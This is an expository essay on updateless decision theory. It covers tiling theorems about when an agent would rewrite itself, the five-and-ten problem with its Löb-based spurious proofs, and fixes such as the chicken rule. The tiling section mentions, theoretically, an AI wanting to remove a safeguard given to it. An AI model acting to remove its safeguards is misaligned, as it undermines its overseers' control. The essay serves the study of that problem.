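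*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement by McAllister, shows the size of this gap more clearly. It defines the mathematical intuition as a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that the programs would have the histories E if the agent returned Y on input X. Whoever specifies the agent has to supply M. The only formal requirement is that, for each X and Y, the probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1, so an agent with absurd beliefs about what its outputs lead to can still follow the rule perfectly.

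### Bayesian behaviour without an update

Unlike a Bayesian, S never conditions on its input X, which would mean discarding the programs that are incompatible with X and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Dai uses an example about an urn to answer the worry that such an agent would ignore evidence even when predicting the weather.

The urn contains five red balls and five white ones, drawn one at a time. Before each draw, S receives the colours drawn so far and returns a probability that the next ball will be red. The world-program then adds to the score the base-2 logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn. A correct prediction made with certainty scores 0, and any other prediction scores below 0. S's goal is the highest average score across all possible orders of the balls.

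A Bayesian would give the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. S can get the same answer by counting. There are 252 equally likely sequences of colours, and its response to "one red ball so far" makes a difference only in the 126 that begin with red. The second ball is red in 56 of these and white in 70. If S answers p, its second prediction adds

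56 × log p + 70 × log(1 − p)

to its total over these sequences, which is highest when p = 56/126 = 4/9. The 126 sequences that begin with white contribute the same amount whatever p is, so S can ignore them or leave them in. Dividing 56 and 70 by 126 would turn them into updated probabilities, but it wouldn't change which p is best.

In Dai's sample run, the fifth red ball is the seventh ball drawn, so S gives red a probability of 0 for the last three draws. The final score is −7.98. The best policy gets that score whatever the order of the balls, because the probabilities it gives to the colours of the ten balls always multiply to 1/252. Dai adds that S could approximate this policy by brute force, generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score.

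The best policy agrees with updating under two conditions, and the urn meets both. S's predictions don't affect which balls come out, and its response to one observation doesn't affect its score after a different one. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), any such effects only need to be negligible.

Whether the conditions hold can depend on a detail of how another agent reasons. Demski and colleagues vary counterfactual mugging by giving Omega a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and on tails gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. The agent sees some practice tosses first. If, on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses,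 that probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw.

### One response or the whole policy

Dai's 2009 design, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses an output only for the input that has arrived. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, the agent's response to o is

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E_prior[u | π*(o) = a].

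Here π* is the agent's name for whatever policy it turns out to have, so the condition after the bar means "I do a when I observe o". The definition refers to itself, which a program can handle by containing a description of its own code. Writing the effect of an action as a conditional expectation is one disputed way to specify Dai's mathematical intuition.

Demski and colleagues use a small experiment to show what can go wrong. Somebody asks an agent to press either a red button or a green one, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. The two requests are different observations, so UDT 1.0 chooses a response to each separately.

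Suppose the agent treats its other press as independent of this one and thinks the other press will be red with probability r. Pressing red is worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so red is better if r is above 2/3. At r = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2. An agent with this prior presses red both times, as it predicted, and leaves with $5.

The two requests are different inputs, and UDT 1.0 doesn't require the prior to connect a program's responses to different inputs. The agent can therefore treat its two presses as unrelated, even though the same program makes both. If it instead thought the other press was equally likely to match this one whichever button it chose, green would always be worth twice as much as red. If the requests looked identical, one response would apply to both, and UDT 1.0 would always press green.

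Dai had noticed the problem himself in 2010, in a game where two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. The copies have the same preferences and do well only if their answers differ. If a copy expects the other to give the same answer as it does, it expects to do badly whichever answer it gives. If it thinks the other is equally likely to say A or B, both answers look equally good, and a tie-breaking rule that ignores the input will make both copies give the same answer.

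Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E_prior[u | π* = π].

The button experiment has four policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, pressing red twice is worth $5, and the other two are worth nothing, so the agent presses green twice whatever it previously expected of itself. In Dai's game, "A on 1, B on 2" ties with "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way, for example by alphabetical order, so they choose the same policy, which has them give different answers.

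As McAllister points out, this calculation doesn't depend on the input. An agent that remembers the result can look up what to do and never has to calculate an expected utility again. A comment on Dai's original post had already described a similar setup, in which the program's creator writes a giant lookup table with the best output for every possible input, and the program returns the entry for X.

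Some of Dai's readers argued that UDT 1.0 could win his game, because he had left the mathematical intuition unspecified and one can write down an intuition with which it wins. For example, copy 1 could be certain that copy 2 will answer B, while copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will answer A. Critics called this cheating, because a mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for estimating how a world-program will run, so its estimates can't be chosen to suit a particular game. The rules don't favour this arrangement over the reverse, so the critics thought a general method should be uncertain between them.

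The defenders replied that a few reasonable conditions, such as requiring the agent's expectations to be certain and to turn out accurate, rule out every intuition that loses this game. They said an arbitrary tie-break could then choose among the rest, but doubted that this would work for games in general. They were right that some UDT 1.0 agents win, but the designer of such an agent has to solve the coordination problem when giving it its beliefs. A UDT 1.1 agent solves the problem itself when it makes its choice.

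### The cost of choosing everything at once

An agent with |A| possible actions after each of |O| possible observations has |A|^|O| policies. An observation includes everything the agent remembers, so this number grows extremely fast. An agent that chooses between two actions ten times, and learns one bit of information between choices, could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A UDT 1.0 agent only has to compare two actions each time. Demski and colleagues prefer UDT 1.0 because no powerful agent could feasibly settle every response in a single computation.

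Work in 2024 on a variant called UDT1.01 examined when an agent can safely choose its responses one at a time. To maximise a sum such as f(x) + g(y), one can choose the best x and the best y separately. An agent's responses separate in the same way if changing one of them makes the same difference to expected utility whatever the agent does elsewhere. The button experiment doesn't meet this condition. If the agent presses green with probability x the first time and y the second time, independently, its expected winnings in dollars are

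10xy + 5(1 − x)(1 − y) = 5 − 5x − 5y + 15xy.

Increasing x helps only if y is above 1/3, which means the second press is red with a probability below 2/3. This is the same threshold as before. The agent can't choose x and y separately because the last term multiplies them.

It isn't enough for each response to have a fixed effect on the probabilities of what the agent observes. In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the probability that it is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent fights. That probability rises steadily with p, but expected utility is

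0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4. An agent that never fights gets 0.5 and one that always fights gets nothing, while one that fights a quarter of the time gets 0.5625 on average. Whether fighting a little more often would help therefore depends on how often the agent already fights.

An agent using UDT1.01 only tries to improve its policy gradually. It starts with a guess about its overall policy, works out which action would be worth taking slightly more often in its present situation, and takes that action. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is below 1/4 and otherwise takes the safe reward. If it predicts itself well, its estimate of that chance should settle near 1/4.

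This is a form of gradient ascent, so the agent can get stuck on a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The hope is that this seldom matters when there are vast numbers of responses to adjust. But the button experiment has only two, and an agent that starts with x and y both below 1/3 will drift towards pressing red both times and stay there.

### Would the agent rewrite itself?

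An agent that foresees its own bad choices has a reason to change how it chooses. For example, if an agent following CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem and can still influence the prediction, it will want to become an agent that takes one box. Demski and colleagues regard this as a kind of inconsistency, since following the theory leads the agent to abandon it. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, because the properties then repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. Their interest is partly practical, since giving an AI system a safeguard it would want to remove is of little use.

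UDT seems likely to tile, because a UDT agent already does what it would have wanted to commit itself to doing. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof. Earlier research had mostly studied agents that must prove their actions acceptable before taking them. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for these agents, because it limits what a formal system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs. Stuart Armstrong had observed that agents reasoning with probabilities don't face this obstacle, although he didn't prove that any of them tile.

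In this model, some actions are self-modifying: they fix how the agent will respond to certain other observations. Each of these actions has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. So for any policy π that involves self-modification, there is an effective policy, eff(π), under which the agent only pretends to modify itself and then chooses the actions that the modification would have forced.

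Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes only Policy Fairness, which means that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility under the prior. For example, a world can fairly punish agents for walking east, since they could walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++.

For any self-modifying policy π_m, the policy eff(π_m) is also available, and it behaves in the same way without self-modification. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy is therefore strictly better than every policy without self-modification, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might be indifferent. The proof depends mainly on Policy Fairness, which rules out any world where an agent is rewarded for rewriting itself instead of just behaving differently.

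Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so no decision depends on trust in another. They want a result that respects the Vingean Principle, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's name for the idea that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do. *Seeking Collaborators* raises a similar objection to reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with that ability could easily trust its later self, but no agent in our universe seems able to have it.

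UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, because it makes each decision only when the observation arrives. But a UDT 1.0 agent sometimes wants to modify itself. In the button experiment with r = 0.8, the best ordinary action is worth $4. If the agent could press green now and also modify itself to press green the second time, it would be sure of $10, so it would pay up to $6 for the modification.

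Any proof for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude cases like this. Theorem 2 does so by assuming Policy Coordination, which requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its individual actions also looks at least as good to the agent. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good.

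Theorem 3 replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. In plain words, where "now" and "later" stand for any two different observations, they are:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response isn't itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Modifying oneself to take an action later has the same expected utility as pretending to modify oneself and then taking that action anyway.
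- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Among all pairs of one action now and one later, some pair is best. The agent may suppose only that it will later take "whichever action belongs to the best pair", without knowing which action that is. It still expects to do at least as well as it would with the best pair.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
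- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose its later action by UDT 1.0's rule, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof starts with an agent that could modify itself now to take some action b later. By Fine-Grained Fairness, modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to do so now and doing b later. That is one pair of actions, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, when that action is evaluated on the supposition that the agent will later do its part of the best pair. Action Coordination lets us replace this supposition with "I will later do whatever looks best on its own". By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain of that, so supposing it doesn't change the action's value. Modifying itself is therefore worth no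 more than the agent's best ordinary action.

In the button experiment with r = 0.8, Action Coordination fails because red looks best on its own but the best pair is green and green. So Theorem 3 still applies only to agents without coordination problems. It adds that the agent reasons from the rule it will follow and doesn't have to know its later action.

### How strong are the assumptions?

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and are especially critical of Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say that it comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 8 if it later does b and 6 if it later does c. Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to expect at least 8 when it supposes only that it will do whatever its calculation favours. But an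 agent that hasn't finished the calculation, and thinks it might make a mistake, could reasonably expect only 7, which would give it a reason to wire in b now.

They also consider the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that these limits could be relaxed considerably, but not completely for an agent that learns from experience, because it can't learn the full effects of a permanent change from any finite amount of experience. Another difficulty is that several of the assumptions concern what the agent expects its own expectations to be. Some frameworks allow probabilities to refer to themselves without contradiction, but the one the paper cites is too demanding for any real computer to run.

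*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is a later attempt to weaken the most troublesome assumption. It has no named author, and nobody appears to have reviewed its proofs. It is posted on a personal website whose owner, in *Welcome to my digital garden!*, gives only the name Ed and mentions studying for a PhD in mathematics.

The note's first result limits how much the agent can gain by modifying itself. If supposing "I will later do whatever belongs to the best pair" makes the agent expect at most ε less than the best pair is worth, then modifying itself is worth at most ε more than its best ordinary action. In the example with 8 and 7, ε is 1. According to the note, the average error falls to zero if the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results. This requires strong assumptions about how the agent's responses to different observations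 are related, such as statistical independence. The agent can do without these assumptions if it commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, while exploring ever more rarely. An agent that decides only once can't do this.

Even if the proofs are correct, they offer limited protection because they concern only an average. An agent's preference for modifying itself could shrink to zero on average and still be positive at particular moments, most likely early on, and the agent could permanently change itself at any one of them.

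Exploration also caused a problem for an earlier argument, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. That argument relies on an inequality that holds if the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility but can fail if the agent sometimes explores. But the rest of the argument needs conditional expectations to be well defined, and exploration is a natural way to ensure this because it gives every action some probability.

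Fine-Grained Fairness may be harder to defend than any of these. Demski had described UDT's stability as a conjecture before he and his colleagues published their theorems. A reply suggested that the conjecture was probably false, based on Finnveden's argument in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*

In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each deploy an agent, and the two agents play a game in which each can pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Each person can deploy either a defect-bot, which never pays, or an updateless agent that uses EDT's standard. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy the updateless agent. She also thinks that two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike, but that her choice of agent is no evidence about anything Bob or his agent does. Neither side can observe or predict the other.

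If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will pay. It reasons that an updateless agent on Bob's side would probably pay too, so paying is worth about −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4, while refusing is worth about nothing. But Alice deploys the defect-bot instead, because it saves her $1 whatever Bob's agent does. If Bob's updateless agent is going to pay, for example, she expects $5 from deploying the defect-bot and only $4 from deploying the updateless agent.

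Alice follows EDT, but the same problem can arise if she is already updateless and is deciding whether to wire her later self to refuse. Fine-Grained Fairness requires the wiring to be worth the same as pretending to do it and then choosing to refuse. But choosing to refuse would be evidence that Bob's agent also refuses, while doing the wiring might not be. If the wiring isn't evidence of this, she does better by her own prior if she wires herself, so UDT doesn't tile.

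Demski replied that such cases do little to undermine the spirit of UDT. Wiring in an action and choosing it later produce the same behaviour, and he expects any proof of this kind to assume that outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour. If UDT fails to tile without that assumption but still chooses a reasonable successor, he would count that as a success.

The person who raised the objection thought the assumption was too big to rely on in practice. When a programmer makes an AI take a certain action, that choice probably correlates with the choices of other humans. If a superintelligence considers the same action a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter, its choice more likely correlates with those of other superintelligences. The programmer could then have reason to fix the AI's action in advance, even if they shared a prior and wanted the same things.

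## What is the five-and-ten problem?

Every version of UDT compares what the agent would get from each of its options, although it will take only one of them. Dai left it to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to work out what would follow from the options the agent doesn't take. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong even in a trivial choice. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Even if it knows its own program and the program that describes its world, and makes no mistakes in logic, it can still conclude that it should take the $5.

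### An agent that searches for proofs

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) represents the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U. A returns the bill the agent takes, and U returns the money the agent ends up with.

```
A():
    for a fixed time, look for proofs of statements of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
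    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 5: return 5
    if A() = 10: return 10
```

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. Like a UDT 1.0 agent, A refers to itself by containing a description of its own code. It takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10.

Such a proof exists, and A always takes the $5 if its search is long enough, even though anyone who reads U can see that the $10 is worth more.

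The reason lies partly in what "if" means in formal logic. The statement "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If A takes the $5, then "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true, even though taking the $10 would have given A $10.

Let S be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". S is true if A takes the $5 and false if A takes the $10. A will take the $5 if it finds a proof of S. So if S has a proof, S is true. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to show that S has a proof, even though such a circular argument would be worthless for most purposes.

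### Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a computer to check whether a list of statements is a proof. Most work on this problem uses Peano arithmetic, whose axioms concern whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs and proofs, because these can be coded as numbers. For any statement S, it can express "S is provable in Peano arithmetic", which logicians write □S.

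We trust Peano arithmetic to prove only truths, so we might expect it to prove □S → S, "if S is provable, then S", for every statement S. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only for statements it can already prove:

If the system proves □S → S, then it proves S.

The proof uses a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". L can refer to itself in much the same way as A can. The system can carry out each of these steps:

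1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is also provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. The system can check a proof of L, so it can also prove that L is provable. Putting these together gives a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
3. By assumption, if S is provable then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what L means, so the system has now proved L.
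5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3, S is true.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. If it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it could also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

### How A comes to take the $5

To apply the theorem to A, we have to show that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S".

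1. Suppose S is provable.
2. If A searches for long enough, it finds a proof of S, unless it finds some other proof with x > y first.
3. Either way, A returns 5.
4. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first clause of S true.
5. A doesn't return 10, so the condition of the second clause is false, which makes that clause true as well.
6. So S is true.

This argument uses only the code of A and U, so the system can carry it out too. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

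Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it is valid and its conclusion is true. A takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't help, since it can only make A more likely to find the proof.

A can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10. This doesn't contradict S. If taking the $10 yields both $0 and $10, it follows that A doesn't take the $10, which is correct.

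### Which searches go wrong?

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having A act only on proofs that favour the $5. If A instead took the $5 by default and switched to the $10 on finding a proof that favoured the $10, the obvious proof would lead it to take the $10. If an agent treats its options evenly, its choice depends on how it searches for proofs.

The agent that started this line of work did treat them evenly. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) describes a program that looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if I return this action, the world returns this utility". It then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. In Newcomb's problem it easily proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so it takes one box.

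Slepnev argued that an if-then statement with a false condition couldn't mislead this agent. Suppose the agent proves that taking the $5 yields $1,000. If that is the highest payoff it has found, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so its proof system has proved something false. A proof system that proves only truths therefore never overrates the action the agent takes. Underrating the $10 does no harm if the agent also finds the obvious proof that taking the $10 yields $10, because it chooses the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

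Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, shows why that proviso matters by building an agent that a spurious proof misleads. He credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs threaten UDT. A separate program, Q, gives this agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Q looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. In fact, any other action yields 10. But if Q finds such a proof, the agent takes action 1 and the statement is true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. A comment on Slepnev's post points out that Q differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that this is enough to make the spurious proof's conclusion true.

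Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to take any action at all. Dai's design therefore needs more than a mathematical intuition that never returns a falsehood.

A search like Q can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose the line of U that returns 10 has to run a long, complicated calculation first. The natural proof has to follow the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs to show that the agent won't reach that line. An agent that checks shorter proofs first will take the $10 in the original problem, where the natural proof is very short, but it may find the spurious proof first when the long calculation is added. Slepnev adds that if the calculation ended by returning 0 instead, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

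In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when search order causes trouble for one simple kind of agent. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable, so the length of proofs doesn't matter. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, which it knows, and stores the first one it can prove the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the first payoff it tries for each action.

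For the two bills, ignoring ties, this result implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. Suppose it tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5. If it can prove that it won't take the $10, then it can prove that taking the $10 yields 0, so it stores 0 and takes the $5. It therefore refuses the $10 if it provably refuses the $10. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent refuses the $10. If it tries 7 first for the $10, a proof that it won't take the $10 would lead it to store 7 and take the $10, so the argument fails.

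For agents without an oracle, the argument also assumes that the time limit is long enough. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but A can only find proofs that fit within its time limit. Logicians have since proved versions of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, and these cover A under that assumption.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had studied agents that take an action once they have proved that it achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. These agents avoid the problem because they only have to prove something about the action they actually take, so the condition in the proof is true. Realistic agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one available, but Fallenstein points out that the problem remains for an agent that departs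 from a fallback option only when it can prove that something else is better. A is an agent of this kind, with the $10 as its fallback.

### Certainty and near-certainty

The difficulty remains when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. In a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post, a reader imagines a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent relies on a function that assigns 99% probability to both "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5", so it takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its condition is false, so checking the function's answers against the facts would never reveal a fault in it.

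EDT instead uses conditional probabilities, which are not the same as the probabilities of "if" statements. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, calculating the expected value of taking the $10 means dividing 0 by 0, so that value is undefined.

This certainty arises in standard Bayesian theory, which requires an agent to give probability 1 to every logical truth. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code and input, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code and input must know what it will do. It can therefore evaluate only the option it will take.

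Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT ignores options it can't evaluate. An agent that follows it and is certain it will take the $5 therefore considers only that option, and takes the $5. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 takes the $10 for the same reason. Both agents follow the rule correctly and have true beliefs about themselves, but the first gets $5 less.

An agent that is nearly, but not completely, certain that it will take the $5 can estimate the value of taking the $10, but that estimate can be almost anything. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.0009 to taking the $10 and getting nothing, and 0.0001 to taking the $10 and getting $10. The total probability of taking the $10 is 0.001, so the agent's expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is (0.0001 × 10) / 0.001 = $1. The $5 looks better, so the agent takes it. It then gets no evidence against the $1 estimate,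 however many times it faces the same choice.

This form of the problem arises only if the agent is somewhat uncertain about the world. If the agent has fully worked out what U does, it knows that taking the $10 always yields $10, so it estimates the value of that action correctly as long as it gives the action a positive probability. The danger is greater for an agent that is still learning how its world works or working out what follows from a complicated program.

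Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, found the same problem in an agent that learns about mathematics. A logical inductor estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements by running a kind of betting market among simple programs called traders. If a trader keeps the market's estimate for the better action low enough, the agent never takes that action, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. Garrabrant regards spurious proofs as another case of this problem.

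An accurate estimate can also mislead the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that almost always takes a suboptimal action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose our agent takes the $10 only when cosmic rays hit it, and would then pay $20 to have its circuits reset. Given that it takes the $10, it expects to be $10 worse off overall, so it takes the $5. It is right that it would be damaged whenever it takes the $10, but deciding to take the $10 wouldn't cause the damage. As in the smoking lesion problem, a common cause links the act to the bad outcome, but here the link exists only because the agent's reasoning leads it to take the $5 whenever cosmic rays don't hit it.

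Demski and Garrabrant use a similar case to argue that a little uncertainty about one's own hardware doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the conditional probabilities well defined without making them sensible. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't solve it either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case.

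### What is wrong with "if I do this, then"?

In both forms of the problem, the facts constrain what the agent believes about the action it takes but barely constrain what it believes about the others. If the agent overestimates an action, it tends to correct the error by taking that action and finding out what it is worth. In the proof-based version, an overestimate would mean that the system had proved a falsehood. If the agent underestimates an action, it does not take that action and so never gets the evidence that would correct the error.

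An agent that is going to take the $5 needs to know what it would get if it took the $10. The answer is a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a computation had an output that it doesn't have. Demski and Garrabrant note that most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover such claims, because they are about something logically impossible. The agent's output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers, so it couldn't have been different.

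An outside observer could try to solve the problem by replacing A() with 10 wherever it appears in U and running the program. Benson-Tilsen grants that one could get correct values by asking what other programs would earn in A's place. But the world may contain things that behave like A without being labelled as A. For example, Omega's model of the agent could be a different program that always gives the same output. If we replaced only A(), the model's output would stay the same, and the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

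Researchers had the agent look for proofs because, as Soares and Fallenstein explain, nobody then has to tell it where its copies are. The agent can find them by proving what follows from its output. To do this, it must be allowed to use any valid inference from "A returns 10", including inferences that are valid only because A doesn't return 10. This freedom helps the agent do well on Newcomb's problem, but it also allows spurious proofs.

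People don't seem to have this trouble. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take the $10. When asked what would happen if she took the $5, she thinks she would have to be blind. The thought is absurd but harmless, since she still takes the $10. A formal agent can have equally absurd beliefs about the $10 and take the $5 because of them. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody yet understands what people are doing when they consider an action they won't take. They aren't predicting that future machines will lose money this way.

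### Why choosing a policy doesn't help

The five-and-ten problem also arises for UDT, even though a UDT agent settles what to do before it learns anything. The choice between the bills involves only one possible observation, so a policy has only one action to specify. Comparing the policies "take the $5" and "take the $10" is therefore the same as comparing the acts.

Using the prior doesn't help either, because the agent's prior already includes knowledge of its own code and anything that follows from it. As Benson-Tilsen notes, an agent that can deduce what it won't do conditions on statements with probability zero. If it can deduce which policy it follows, the expected utilities of all other policies are undefined.

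A larger set of observations only adds more policies that the agent can't evaluate. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 in expectation under the prior. An agent whose prior assigns probability 1 to refusing can't do that calculation, because it requires supposing that the agent pays. The agent may then refuse Omega without comparing the two policies.

Soares and Fallenstein show that spurious proofs also affect policies. They consider a procedure that identifies a program's best policy by going through the outcomes from best to worst and looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one. In one example, the program always outputs Low, and the policies High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure can prove that the program doesn't choose Med, so it can also prove that "if the program chooses Med, the outcome is 3". It may therefore identify Med as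 the best policy. The error makes an untaken option look too good, and it persists because the program outputs Low whatever policy the procedure identifies.

When a policy leads to different outcomes by chance, the procedure would need expected utilities instead of proofs of a single outcome. Soares and Fallenstein point out that conditioning on the policy then brings back the problem of events with probability zero. An agent that supposes it has a policy it doesn't have must also decide what else to change. Omega's prediction should change with the policy, but the result of an unrelated calculation should not. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general account of which mathematical facts should change.

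## Which repairs stop an agent from taking the five?

Most proposed repairs for the five-and-ten problem try to keep the agent from becoming certain of what it won't do, because an agent that can't rule out any of its actions in advance never has to reason about an impossible one.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out the best-known repair in 2011. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

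Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds the rule into an agent that can ask a halting oracle whether Peano arithmetic proves a given statement. The agent works as follows:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action such that Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff".
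3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Peano arithmetic proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, because both facts follow from the code of the world-program. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, the two results about the $10 would together imply that the agent doesn't take it. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10.

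The argument from Löb's theorem fails because it needs the step "if I provably refuse the $10, I refuse it", and this agent would respond to a proof of refusal by taking the $10. The agent never has to act on such a proof, because taking the $10 would make the proof's conclusion false, and Peano arithmetic never proves a false statement about what the agent won't do.

Slepnev's earlier agent searched for proofs up to a maximum length. He disliked having to choose that length, since nothing about the world determines it. The new agent takes whichever action its formal system proves to be best, if there is one, regardless of the length or order of the proofs.

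One drawback of the rule is that it needs a halting oracle, which no ordinary program can implement. Step 2 also requires a provable payoff for every action, and Slepnev doesn't specify what the agent should choose if one is missing. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could delete the rule would keep it. The agent also can't tell that its proofs about payoffs are the right ones, although we can. In reply to a reader, Slepnev agreed that the formal system can't prove that it has no spurious proofs.

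### Searching from the best outcome down

The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe looks for proofs about the best outcomes first. It can misjudge other programs, but when it chooses its own policy, it has much the same effect as the chicken rule. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the procedure won't choose a particular policy. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that choosing that policy leads to the best outcome, because a false condition implies anything. The procedure would return a policy of this kind, contradicting the proof that it doesn't, so no such proof exists.

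This works because it turns any mistake into an overestimate, which the agent would refute by acting on it. Benson-Tilsen found the same thing in his simple agents, where the only search order that guarantees the best available result in every problem is one that tries the highest possible payoff first for every action.

One can also do without the oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to translate such an agent into provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. The agent and its world become a set of formulas that refer to each other, and an ordinary program can work out which are true. This version is called modal UDT.

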